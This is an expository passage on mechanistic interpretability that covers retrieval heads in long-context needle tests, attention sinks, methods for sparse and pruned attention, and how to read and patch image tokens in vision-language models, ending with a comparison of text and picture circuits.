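Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to look for the attention heads that fetch the needle. One of their needles recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, they check every head at each new token. A head counts as copying a token if the position it attends to most lies inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. If $K$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $C_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

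$$S_h=\frac{|C_h\cap K|}{|K|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. For each model, Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

Between 45 and 73% of heads never copied anything from the needle. Only 3 to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling a head a retrieval head, and this share was similar in all four model families. When the researchers disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, and tested the models on new needles, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Disabling randomly chosen heads lowered scores much less.

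Disabling more heads also changed the errors. At first, the model left out details, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park. Later it invented fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered the score by up to 23.1%.

Models with short context windows already have retrieval heads. Llama 2 7B, which accepts 4,000 tokens, has largely the same ones as a version extended to 80,000 tokens. A researcher who finds these heads on shorter inputs may therefore have found the right ones to study on longer inputs.

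The score identifies the heads but reveals little about how they recognise the needle. Once the model has written "eat a", an ordinary induction head could supply "sandwich" by finding "eat a" in the document and copying the next word. A head that only continues a copy in this way could score 0.9 on a ten-token needle by copying every token except the first. The search is also easier than it would be in the tenant's file, which contains several addresses, because the haystack is unrelated to the needle.

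### Training on answers without retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve models. In their method, RetMask, a model answers the same instruction twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads disabled. They then train the intact model to prefer its own answer, using a standard technique called direct preference optimization:

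$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y^+$ is the intact model's answer, and $y^-$ is the model's answer without its retrieval heads. $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training and $\pi_\theta$ gives those during training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when $y^+$ becomes more likely relative to $y^-$.

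Training on any damaged model's answers might help a little, so Ma and Okazaki repeated the procedure with other heads disabled. These are the average scores on HELMET, a benchmark with seven kinds of long-input task, at 128,000 tokens:

| Heads disabled for the rejected answers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
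| Random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Retrieval heads (RetMask) | 48.68 | 45.62 |

About a third of Llama's 2.28-point gain also appears when the disabled heads are unrelated to retrieval. In Qwen3, disabling random heads worked slightly better than disabling retrieval heads at this length. Llama improved most on writing answers with citations (from 3.09 to 5.25) and on ranking passages by relevance (from 13.73 to 18.16). Its score on artificial recall tests, which most resemble the needle test, was already 95.13 and barely changed.

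Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama, a few heads do most of the copying, so disabling 40 of them produces clearly worse answers for the model to learn from. In Qwen3, copying is spread across many heads. Even when 79 are disabled, the others compensate, so the answers change less. The gains in four models fit this account, but one of the four writes out its reasoning before answering, which makes its retrieval scores hard to compare with the others'.

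Ma and Okazaki identified the heads on texts of up to 5,000 tokens and trained on instructions that averaged 64 tokens, yet performance improved at 128,000 tokens. Retrieval scores rose mostly in the heads they had disabled when generating the rejected answers. This supports the view that these heads matter in long documents, although it does not explain what determines which text they copy.

### Attention sinks

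A head's attention weights at each position must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the input is relevant. It often attends to the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Wu and colleagues examined answers that a model had invented with all its heads enabled, and found that the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token. When the model instead quoted the wrong passage, the retrieval heads were active but attending to the wrong part of the input.

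A large attention weight therefore does not necessarily mean the head copied much, because the weight only scales the output of the OV circuit. Suppose the head gives the first token a weight of 0.9, but the OV circuit turns that token into a vector of length 0.1, so the token contributes a vector of length 0.09. Another token with a weight of only 0.05 but an OV output of length 4 contributes a vector of length 0.2, more than twice as long.

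Even a large contribution may not affect the answer if later layers don't use it, so researchers still need knockout or patching to test whether it does.

### Five trillion weights

In a prompt of $T$ tokens, each head has one weight for every pair of a position with itself or an earlier position. With $H$ heads, the total is

$$H\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which produce 17,280 attention weights for a 15-token sentence, few enough to look through as pictures. For 300 tokens, they produce about 6.5 million. A model with 1,024 heads, a common number at 7 or 8 billion parameters, produces about 5 trillion for 100,000 tokens.

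Storing the attention tables is itself a problem. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues calculate in *Stream* (2025) that one head's full attention table at 100,000 tokens takes 20 gigabytes. At that rate, the 272 heads of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need 5.4 terabytes. They give 3.84 terabytes, which does not match their figure for one head. The limited attention window in most of Gemma's layers would leave many entries empty, but the rest would still be far too many for a researcher to inspect.

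These demands help explain why researchers keep prompts short. Rosser and colleagues note that many recent studies explicitly leave contexts of more than 100 tokens to future work. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that the field typically uses fairly short contexts and controlled tasks, where researchers can analyse circuits precisely.

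Most attention weights are close to zero. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, Synk, Hoover and colleagues (2025) let each head attend only to its highest-scoring tokens. Models kept over 95% of their benchmark performance while attending to less than 2% of the input. The method was meant to save memory, but the result suggests that an explanation could also ignore most links between tokens. At 100,000 tokens, however, 2% is still 2,000 tokens per head for every word the model writes, and the scores don't identify which of those tokens were necessary for the answer.

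### Retraining a model to attend to less

Draye and colleagues changed the model instead of the analysis. They added a gate to every attention link, which is either open (1) or closed (0), and trained the model further to close as many gates as possible. In the notation used for attention heads above, a head now adds

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

to position $i$. The model computes the probability that gate $G_{ij}$ is open from the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. Training minimises the expected number of open gates on condition that the loss, which measures errors in predicting the next token, stays at or below a target close to the original model's loss. If the loss rises above the target, training automatically puts less pressure on the gates.

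GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, with little loss in prediction. The attention sink also largely disappeared in GPT-2. From the sixth layer onwards, heads put almost no attention on the first token, while heads in the original model put a lot there. This is probably because a head with closed gates can copy nothing, so it no longer needs somewhere to put unused attention.

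The resulting circuits are much smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 to explain 90% of its behaviour when copying a string of letters, compared with 61 in the original. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", down from more than forty in the original. The researchers could trace which features made these five heads attend to "large", so for this short prompt the method helps explain the computation as well as locate it.

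But the explanation describes the retrained model rather than the original. The most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2 overlapped by only 40 to 50%, and the individual attention links by 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues accept this, since they want retraining to reorganise the model's computation into something simpler. Anyone who needs to explain a model already in use would have to replace it with the sparse version first.

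The training sequences were 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. A preliminary test of longer inputs used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with a window of 8,192 tokens and about 0.4% of attention active. This sparse model's accuracy on the needle test was 0.919, compared with 0.918 for an ordinary model with the same further training. On a second retrieval task, finding a passkey, the sparse model scored 0.922 and the ordinary model 0.925.

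The model can therefore still retrieve, but this test does not show how. A circuit with a small percentage of the possible links can also still be large at this length. If the 0.4% refers to all possible links to the same or earlier positions, each head still has about 134,000 open links over the full window. Draye and colleagues call the interpretability of models at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

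### Sorting attention patterns as pictures

A person can recognise an induction head from the diagonal stripe in its attention pattern. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to recognise such patterns automatically. The model receives an attention pattern as a picture of 256 by 256 weights, half of it hidden, and learns to fill in the hidden half. To do so, it has to represent the stripes, lines and blocks that patterns have in common. The researchers first put the weights on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise the few tokens that receive most of the attention would dominate the training.

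The attention patterns came from three StarCoder2 models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, as they completed real Java code. For each head, Katzy and colleagues grouped similar patterns and tried to predict from the groups alone whether the model's completion was correct. Accuracy ranged from 55 to 70% on a test set in which half the completions were correct, and was highest for predicting the end of a line. Attention patterns contain some information about errors, but not enough to detect them reliably.

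The researchers also disabled the heads that were most informative for this prediction. In the best case, the 15-billion-parameter model gained a net 271 correct answers on 2,000 prompts, or 13.6 percentage points. Disabling a few heads helped whether their patterns had predicted correct or incorrect answers, but performance collapsed when too many were disabled. So even when a head's pattern predicts a correct answer, the head may not have helped produce it. Katzy and colleagues describe their method as a way to find heads that deserve closer study, not as an explanation of what the heads do.

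They fixed every input at 256 tokens, so all the attention pictures were the same size. Their image model divides each picture into squares of 32 by 32 weights, and 36 squares cover the half that contains attention. At 100,000 tokens, each head's picture would need about 4.9 million squares. Shrinking the picture first would reduce that number, but the averaging might hide a single link to the right clause.

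### Pruning attention in blocks

Rosser and colleagues designed Stream for long inputs from the start. It never builds the full attention table. Instead, it divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens, roughly a sentence, and searches for the $k$ earlier blocks that matter most to each block:

1. Split the earlier text into $k$ large sections.
2. Divide the sections further, estimate which parts have the highest attention scores, and discard the rest.
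3. Repeat until $k$ single blocks remain.

The search runs separately for every head. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and its memory use grows in proportion to the length. A second search then finds the smallest $k$ at which the pruned model still produces the same two consecutive tokens as the original model. This test is lenient because the answers may diverge at the third token.

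In needle tests with 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 still found the needle after Stream removed 90 to 96% of its attention links. To see which links mattered, Rosser and colleagues used a 1,000-token text with the needle near the middle. The model found the needle with $k=6$ but not with $k=3$, so they subtracted the smaller set of links from the larger. The remaining links suggested two routes from the needle to the answer, one through blocks shortly after the needle and one through the last few blocks of the text.

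This locates possible routes but does not explain why the heads attend along them. Stream keeps the blocks with the highest attention scores, so an attention sink may survive the pruning even if the model uses no information from it, and sinks did appear along the routes. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs. At 20,000 tokens, 4% of the links is still about 8 million per head, more than all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have in total over 300 tokens. Grouping the links into blocks reduces the count to several thousand per head.

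Stream also introduced errors. In texts of more than 8,000 tokens, the pruned model often failed to find needles near the end, whereas ordinary models tend to have trouble with the middle. Stream keeps the same number $k$ of earlier blocks for every block, so it prunes more severely near the end, where there are many more earlier blocks. Rosser and colleagues suggest letting $k$ vary. They also tried the method on models' written reasoning and found that the heads with the most concentrated attention differed between context lengths, which made them harder to identify in longer texts.

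### Counting records in a long document

Needle tests usually require a model to find one fact, while a question such as "How many times was the rent late?" requires it to find every relevant fact. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to twenty short records about cities through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. They compared models that answer immediately with models that first write out their reasoning, in twelve groups.

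The design varies the number of records and the length of the text separately. In passages of only 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of immediate answers fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Written reasoning helped greatly when there were more records, but it was less reliable in longer texts. With five records, a small Gemma 4 model that reasoned first was right every time at 1,000 tokens and 43.3% of the time at 20,000.

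Shan and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the second result. If the model misses each record with probability $\gamma$, independently of the others, it finds all $N$ with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. A 5% miss rate would give it a 77% chance of finding all five records in a set of five, but only a 36% chance of finding all twenty in a set of twenty. Longer texts raise the miss rate, and the effect compounds with each additional record.

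To examine the mechanisms, the researchers used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the small Gemma 4 model on passages of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answer immediately, some heads spread their attention over all the records at once. Shan and colleagues measure this with

$$B_h=\frac{M_h\,e^{H_h}}{N}$$

where $M_h$ is the share of the head's attention that falls on records and $H_h$ is the entropy of how it divides that share among them. The term $e^{H_h}$ works as an effective number of records. If a head places 0.6 of its attention evenly on ten records, it scores 0.6. If it places all 0.6 on one of them, it scores 0.06. Disabling the highest-scoring heads changed Qwen's count by 54.5% on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. The models' vectors at successive records were hard to tell apart, which may be why adding them up gives unreliable totals.

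When the models write out a list first, other heads attend to one record at a time, just before the model writes it. Disabling these heads raised Qwen's rate of failing to list the correct next record by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 for random heads. The model then gets the final count from the few lines of its list instead of searching through 10,000 tokens. After Qwen had written the list, erasing its vectors for the original records left its accuracy at 97%, while erasing its vectors for the list reduced accuracy to 1%.

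The model also has to keep track of where it is in the passage. Shan and colleagues tested this on lists without numbers by copying the vectors from one item over those at an earlier one, such as from the fourth item to the third. If these vectors track progress, the model should then skip the fourth item and write the fifth. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21, and both almost always continued correctly from there. Without vectors copied from a later item, Qwen skipped ahead in none of its trials and Gemma in two.

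This causal result about a computation that runs through a long text goes further than locating the heads. But the copied vectors contain the content of the fourth record as well as its number, so the model might be following "four found so far" or "continue after the record about Lisbon". Shan and colleagues have not yet identified the circuit that updates these vectors each time the model finds a record.

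## What single image tokens represent

In the needle tests, researchers know which tokens contain the answer and can read them. This is harder when the answer is in a photograph. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a kitchen and asks what is on the table, and the answer is "a mug". LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, receives the picture as 576 image tokens, one for each square of a 24 by 24 grid. Image tokens have no entries in the vocabulary, so researchers can't look one up and read "mug".

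The grid also cuts across the outlines of objects. The mug might cover a dozen squares, and a square at its edge might contain part of the handle, some table and some wall. Many common words, by contrast, are single tokens.

Small, controlled changes are also harder to make in images. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" changes one word and leaves a natural sentence. Replacing the mug with a bowl requires redrawing part of the picture, including the shadow on the table. The image encoder then mixes information across the whole picture, so tokens far from the mug may change too.

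### Removing an object's tokens

Because of this mixing, information about the mug may not stay in the squares that show it. Earlier work on image encoders found a few background tokens with unusually large vectors that seemed to describe the whole image, and a language model might rely mainly on those tokens. Neo, Ong and colleagues tested this in LLaVA 1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024).

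They used photographs with marked objects and chose objects that filled about 2 to 4% of the picture. They also covered each object with noise and kept the picture only if the model then failed to identify the object. This excluded objects the model could guess from the rest of the scene and left 4,318 pictures.

The researchers then replaced selected image tokens with an average image token, computed from 50,000 other pictures. They checked whether the model still mentioned the object in a description and still answered "Yes" when asked if it was there. For a separate set of 100 hand-picked pictures, they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?". These are the percentages of initially correct answers that became wrong:

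| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and tokens up to two squares away | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Tokens with the highest gradients | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Object information is therefore mostly local, and the model hardly needs the tokens with large vectors for this task. However, some of the information extends beyond the object's own squares. The drop of over 70% that the paper highlights includes the adjacent tokens, while the object's own tokens account for only 33% on the same test. The encoder may have spread information to the neighbouring tokens, or the marked outlines may not match the grid exactly.

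The sample for the first two tests also seems to be smaller than 4,318. Apart from the random-token results, the published percentages for these tests all match fractions of 39 (71.79%, for example, is 28 out of 39), which suggests about forty pictures. The pattern was the same in a second model, LLaVA-Phi, where replacing the object and adjacent tokens made 83 to 96% of answers wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens made at most 9% wrong.

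### The logit lens

These tests locate the information but do not make it readable. For that, Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which a model normally uses only after its last layer, to the vector $x_i^{\ell}$ at any position $i$ after any layer $\ell$:

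$$\text{scores}=W_U\,x_i^{\ell}$$

The highest-scoring word serves as a label. For "The Colosseum is in", the lens might already give "Rome" at the last position several layers before the end. This makes sense for text because training pushes the final vector at each position towards the next token, and every layer adds to the same residual stream. LLaVA isn't trained to predict the next word at image positions, so Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked there.

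It produced words that fit the picture, sometimes in detail. On a patterned sweater, for instance, it returned "diam", presumably the start of "diamond". The researchers measured this on 170 pictures with larger objects, choosing the best layer for each picture. On average, 23.7% of the object's tokens gave the correct name, and the best layer was around the 26th of 33. In a small Qwen2-VL model, only 6.5% did. Choosing the layer this way somewhat inflates both percentages.

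Decoding an image token to a readable word does not prove that the model uses that word. In a picture of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers, possibly the number of apples. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens, the model's description stayed the same.

If the image comes before the user's question in the input, the words decoded at an image token also can't depend on the question, because a token can't attend to later ones. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) makes this point about its own logit-lens results. Tokens on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards, whether the user asks about the plate's colour or its shape. The model selects the relevant word later, when text tokens attend to the image.

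Neo and colleagues used attention knockout to study how information moves from object tokens to the final position. When they stopped the final position from attending to the object tokens and adjacent tokens in layers 15 to 24, the model kept 82% of its correct answers. Blocking the same attention in the first ten layers had no effect, so the direct transfer seems to happen fairly late.

But the model kept 67% of its correct answers when they applied the block to all layers, so most answers did not need this direct route. This may be explained by a finding in *What's in the Image?* (2024). When image tokens could not directly influence the generated text, the model could still describe the picture from what the question's tokens had gathered. In the kitchen example, some information about the mug may first travel to the question's tokens and from there to the answer.

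### Comparing image tokens with words in context

Logit-lens labels for image tokens can be poor even in late layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that late-layer image tokens in the models it studies often decode to commas, "a" or "in". Once a component that the image-token vectors shared with text in general was removed, the same tokens decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The vectors already contained this information, but the shared component had mostly determined the lens's output.

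Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, replaced the vocabulary with words in context. They ran about 3 million short captions through the language model and saved the vectors for their words at eight layers. For an image token with vector $x$, they then found the five saved vectors $r$ with the highest cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,r)=\frac{x^{\top}r}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

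and returned the corresponding words with their captions. The saved vectors may come from a different layer than the image token. A token on a clock tower, for example, matched "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

To evaluate the labels, the researchers gave GPT-5 the picture with a box around the token and its eight neighbours, plus five words from one of the methods. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 marked at least one word as fitting. The researchers compared GPT-5's ratings with human ones on 1,020 cases and found substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

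On average across 15 models and all layers, this method made 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a method that compares image tokens with the vocabulary's input vectors. The logit lens did better in late layers, reaching 60 to 80% in some models. The new method's results ranged from 86% in the 7-billion-parameter Molmo to about a third in two models with more than 30 billion parameters.

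The two methods differ most clearly on pictures of text. On a picture of the word "couch", the new method returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato". The logit lens had predicted a plausible next word, as it would for text.

The 68% depends on a lenient standard, because a word also counts if it is only conceptually related or describes something elsewhere in the picture. The captions also describe photographs, so even a loose match tends to be a word for something visible. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, which compared tokens inside marked objects with the vocabulary's input vectors and required the object's exact label to be among the five closest words. About 2% of these tokens passed at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. A token on the mug may therefore be close to "cup", "white" and "handle"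 but still fail because "mug" is not among its five closest words.

Fan and colleagues also tested how much a single token can hold by drawing small objects and characters that each fit into one square. The model recognised six of the objects and gave the correct colour and number for five of them. But when an object and its surroundings had different colours, the model often named the colour of the surroundings. A single word therefore can't describe everything that some tokens represent, and it may not describe the object in the square.

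Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the descriptions affect what the model does. Their method improves on the logit lens for reading image tokens, but researchers still need interventions to find out which tokens an answer depends on.

### Tokens that draw attention without local content

Researchers often lay a model's attention weights over a picture as a heat map to show what the model is "looking at". *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that these maps often highlight the same irrelevant spots whatever word the model is processing. In one picture, the maps for "knife" and "cup" shared these spots. A user who saw such a spot on a bare kitchen wall might conclude that the model had mistaken part of the wall for a cup.

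The spots are attention sinks. Kang and colleagues recognised them by extreme values in a few fixed entries of the vector, the same entries that are extreme in the sinks of the underlying text model. If $D$ is the set of these entries and $n$ is the length of the vector $x$, the score is

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D}\frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}x[k]^2}}$$

Tokens counted as sinks if they scored 20 or more, where a score of 20 means that one entry in the token's vector is 20 times the vector's typical size. When the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to the sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it sharply. The sinks received a lot of attention, but the attention heads copied little from them.

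Kang and colleagues also took the heads that focus most on relevant parts of the picture and moved their attention from sinks to other image tokens. This improved LLaVA 1.5 slightly, for example from 62.0 to 63.5 on a visual question-answering test. When they did this in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. Fan and colleagues removed the image sinks from the input and found that attention shifted to sinks in the text, with no loss of performance.

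Some sinks originate in the image encoder, and researchers disagree about what these contain. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified three to five tokens per picture with very large encoder vectors. On average, each received 1.13% of the attention from the generated text, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. When the researchers decoded image tokens from 300 pictures of cats, these sinks gave "cat" and related words far more often than other tokens did. The sinks alone also worked well as the visual input for questions about the overall content of simple pictures.

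Fan and colleagues dispute that encoder sinks carry image-specific information. They found that the average encoder sink was almost identical across 1,000 pictures (cosine similarity above 0.99), and that removing the sinks changed LLaVA's average score only from 52.7 to 52.8. They also report that the language model largely ignores them, which is hard to reconcile with the attention that Luo and colleagues measured in the same model.

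The other findings are easier to reconcile. A few huge entries in a vector dominate the cosine similarity, so two sinks could look almost identical and still differ in the smaller entries that distinguish a cat from a person. A summary of the picture can also be enough to answer easy questions, yet unnecessary when hundreds of other tokens contain the same information. Under either account, a bright spot on the wall in a heat map doesn't mean that the model used information about the wall.

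Many other tokens receive little attention and contribute almost nothing. Fan and colleagues classify about 30% of LLaVA's image tokens as "dead" because their vectors hardly vary between pictures. Removing them raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing as many of the remaining tokens lowered it to 50.1.

Attention is more informative once researchers know which heads matter. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studies pictures that contradict common knowledge and identifies the heads that favour the picture. Zeroing the image tokens that these heads attended to most had a clearer effect on the answer than zeroing those with the highest gradients.

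### Choosing a second picture for patching

For images, the choice of the second input for activation patching can easily distort the result. One option is random noise, which *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds to all image tokens until accuracy falls to chance, before restoring one component at a time. This is simple and works for any picture, but noise can distort the results, as it did for facts in GPT-2 XL. It also obscures the rest of the kitchen along with the mug, so a component that restores the answer "mug" may carry only the information that the picture shows a kitchen.

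A plain grey picture is a valid image, but its emptiness may itself trigger unusual behaviour. An unrelated photograph avoids that problem but may contain the same object as the original. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares grey pictures, noise and unrelated photographs in Google's PaliGemma 2, keeping the text fixed and measuring how strongly selected features remain active. Features related to safety lost 21.8% of their activation with a grey picture, 8.6% with noise and 4.2% with another photograph. For features related to reading text, the losses were 36.8%, 28.7% and 16.6%. The choice of replacement could therefore change whether a researcher concludes that the safety features depend much on the image.

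The closest equivalent to swapping "Colosseum" and "Louvre" is a pair of pictures that differ in one meaningful respect. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) introduced such pairs as an alternative to noise, masking and pixel replacement, which all produce unnatural images. *V-SEAM* (2025) describes edits to an object, an attribute or a relation between objects, so a researcher could change the mug's colour without removing the mug. These pairs take more work to create, and the editing may introduce other differences, such as in lighting.

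Researchers can also keep the picture and change the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) showed models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked either about the picture or about what is normally true, then patched activations between the two runs at the last position. This avoids damaging the picture and shows where the model resolves the conflict between the picture and its prior knowledge. But if the picture comes before the prompt, the activations at its tokens are identical in both runs, so patching them reveals nothing.

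Researchers can follow a visual difference through a model's layers by editing one region of a picture. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses pairs of pictures that differ in one marked region and lead a model to different judgements about safety. In all three models tested, patching that region's tokens in early layers shifted the judgement substantially, but usually not completely. This fits Neo and colleagues' evidence that information about an object spreads beyond the squares it occupies.

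In late layers, patching the final position worked almost perfectly. In the layers in between, patching either the region's tokens or the final position had little effect. Patching the most important word in the prompt also had little effect, so the information had not simply moved to that word. It may have been spread over several text tokens, which would match the indirect route in *What's in the Image?*, but patching one place at a time could not show this.

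### Whether methods for text carry over

Lin, Basu and colleagues concluded in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (February 2025) that methods for language models extend to multimodal models "with moderate adjustments", particularly if researchers treat text and images alike. The exceptions were putting visual vectors into human terms, which they thought required new methods, and extracting circuits, which they considered an open problem. Agarwal argued in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (June 2025) that activation patching, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens rest on assumptions that do not carry over to multimodal models.

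Agarwal tested the logit lens on a model that combines text with graphs (networks of linked items). The labels at the graph tokens hardly changed from layer to layer, which Agarwal attributed to the lack of next-token training at those positions. LLaVA's image tokens also lack such training, but their labels become more accurate in later layers, so the result for graphs does not generalise to images.

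Agarwal is right that the output vocabulary is often a poor reference for non-text tokens, as the 24% average for the logit lens suggests. But Krojer and colleagues' fix needed only about 13 hours of preparation and 26 gigabytes of storage for each language model, and no additional training.

Agarwal also cites the token replacements by Neo and colleagues as evidence that gradient-based explanations are ineffective for multimodal models. Replacing the 40 highest-gradient tokens made the model omit the object from about half of its descriptions, compared with 2% for random tokens. Choosing tokens by gradient worked less well than choosing them by the object's location, but far better than choosing them at random.

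In three models, patching the locally edited region of an image moved the judgement in the expected direction. This is evidence against Agarwal's objection that multimodal models mix their inputs so thoroughly that changing one part has unpredictable effects on the rest. The shifts were incomplete, however, which shows that a region's tokens are not a self-contained unit. The patching procedure is the same as for text, so adapting it to images is mostly a matter of choosing the pictures.

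Agarwal's objection to sparse autoencoders is stronger. He argues that researchers must either train one for each type of input and miss the interactions, or train a joint one that quickly becomes unmanageable. In a model like LLaVA, image and text tokens share one residual stream, so a single autoencoder can in principle cover both, but it may still be unclear whether a feature responds to the picture or the text. In PaliGemma 2, the text-reading features kept 63% of their activation when the picture was blank, which researchers could discover only by changing the picture while keeping the prompt fixed.

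Agarwal's broadest claim is that multimodal models contain nothing equivalent to a circuit. The experiments on image tokens do not settle this, because they show which tokens and layers hold information but do not trace all the heads and MLPs that turn it into an answer. Testing the claim requires a task for which researchers can extract the model's circuit for both text and picture inputs, such as the sums that Nikankin and colleagues used.

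## The same task given as text and as a picture

Researchers can extract circuits from multimodal models, at least for simple tasks, contrary to Agarwal's broadest claim. Nikankin and colleagues did so for five tasks in three vision-language models. Each task presents the same information either as text or as a picture. Models usually answer the text version more accurately, so the researchers compared the circuits for the two versions of each task to find out why.

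### Five tasks in two formats

In the text version of the counting task, a model might receive the list "banana cup ball banana cup book banana" and be asked how many bananas it contains. In the picture version, it receives an image of three bananas, two cups, a ball and a book, and the same question. The correct answer is "3" both times. Every list has seven objects of up to four kinds. An image generator produced the pictures, and the researchers checked each one by hand because the generator often drew the wrong number of objects.

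For arithmetic, the model gets a calculation such as "56 + 14", either typed or printed in black on a white picture. For spatial ordering, it has to name the colour of an object in a row, such as the third of four, from a sentence or a rendered scene. For factual recall, it gets the name or photograph of an athlete, musician or landmark and has to give the sport, instrument or country. The researchers removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball. For sentiment analysis, the model has to call a scene happy, sad or neutral from a 20-token description or a picture generated from such a description.

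The three models are Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, and Pixtral and Gemma 3 with 12 billion each. These are their accuracies in per cent, with text first and pictures second:

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Spatial ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
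| Gemma 3 | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Pixtral did better with pictures than with text on counting and spatial ordering, so text does not always have the advantage, though it usually does. Pixtral also got about three quarters of the calculations wrong in both formats, and a circuit is harder to interpret when the model mostly fails the task.

### Two circuits for each task

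Nikankin and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP neuron, at each position, as a separate part. They score the parts by attribution patching with integrated gradients, using five interpolation points. They pair each prompt with a randomly chosen prompt from the same task that has a different answer. They then rank the parts by score and take the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80% on prompts they did not use for scoring.

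The researchers report that the text circuits contain 7% of the model's parts on average and the picture circuits 15%, though the sizes in their table average 5.3% and 13.1%. They attribute the difference to the larger number of image tokens, since covering more positions takes more parts. But if each part is counted separately at each position, the model's total also grows with the input, so a longer input doesn't necessarily raise the percentage.

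The choice of the second prompt may also contribute. Replacing one list of seven words with another changes only a few tokens, while replacing one generated picture with another also changes the background, the lighting and the placement of the objects. Parts of the model that respond to these differences may then also receive some score.

### How many parts the circuits share

To compare the circuits, the researchers divide each prompt into three parts. The data positions hold the list or the picture, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. The query and generation positions match across formats because their text is nearly the same. At the data positions, individual words don't correspond to individual image tokens, so the researchers compare only which heads and neurons appear in each circuit and ignore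 the positions where those components act.

Their measure starts from the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. They calculate this ratio $J$ separately for heads and neurons, average the two, and then correct for the overlap $J_{\text{random}}$ between random circuits of the same sizes:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{J-J_{\text{random}}}{1-J_{\text{random}}}$$

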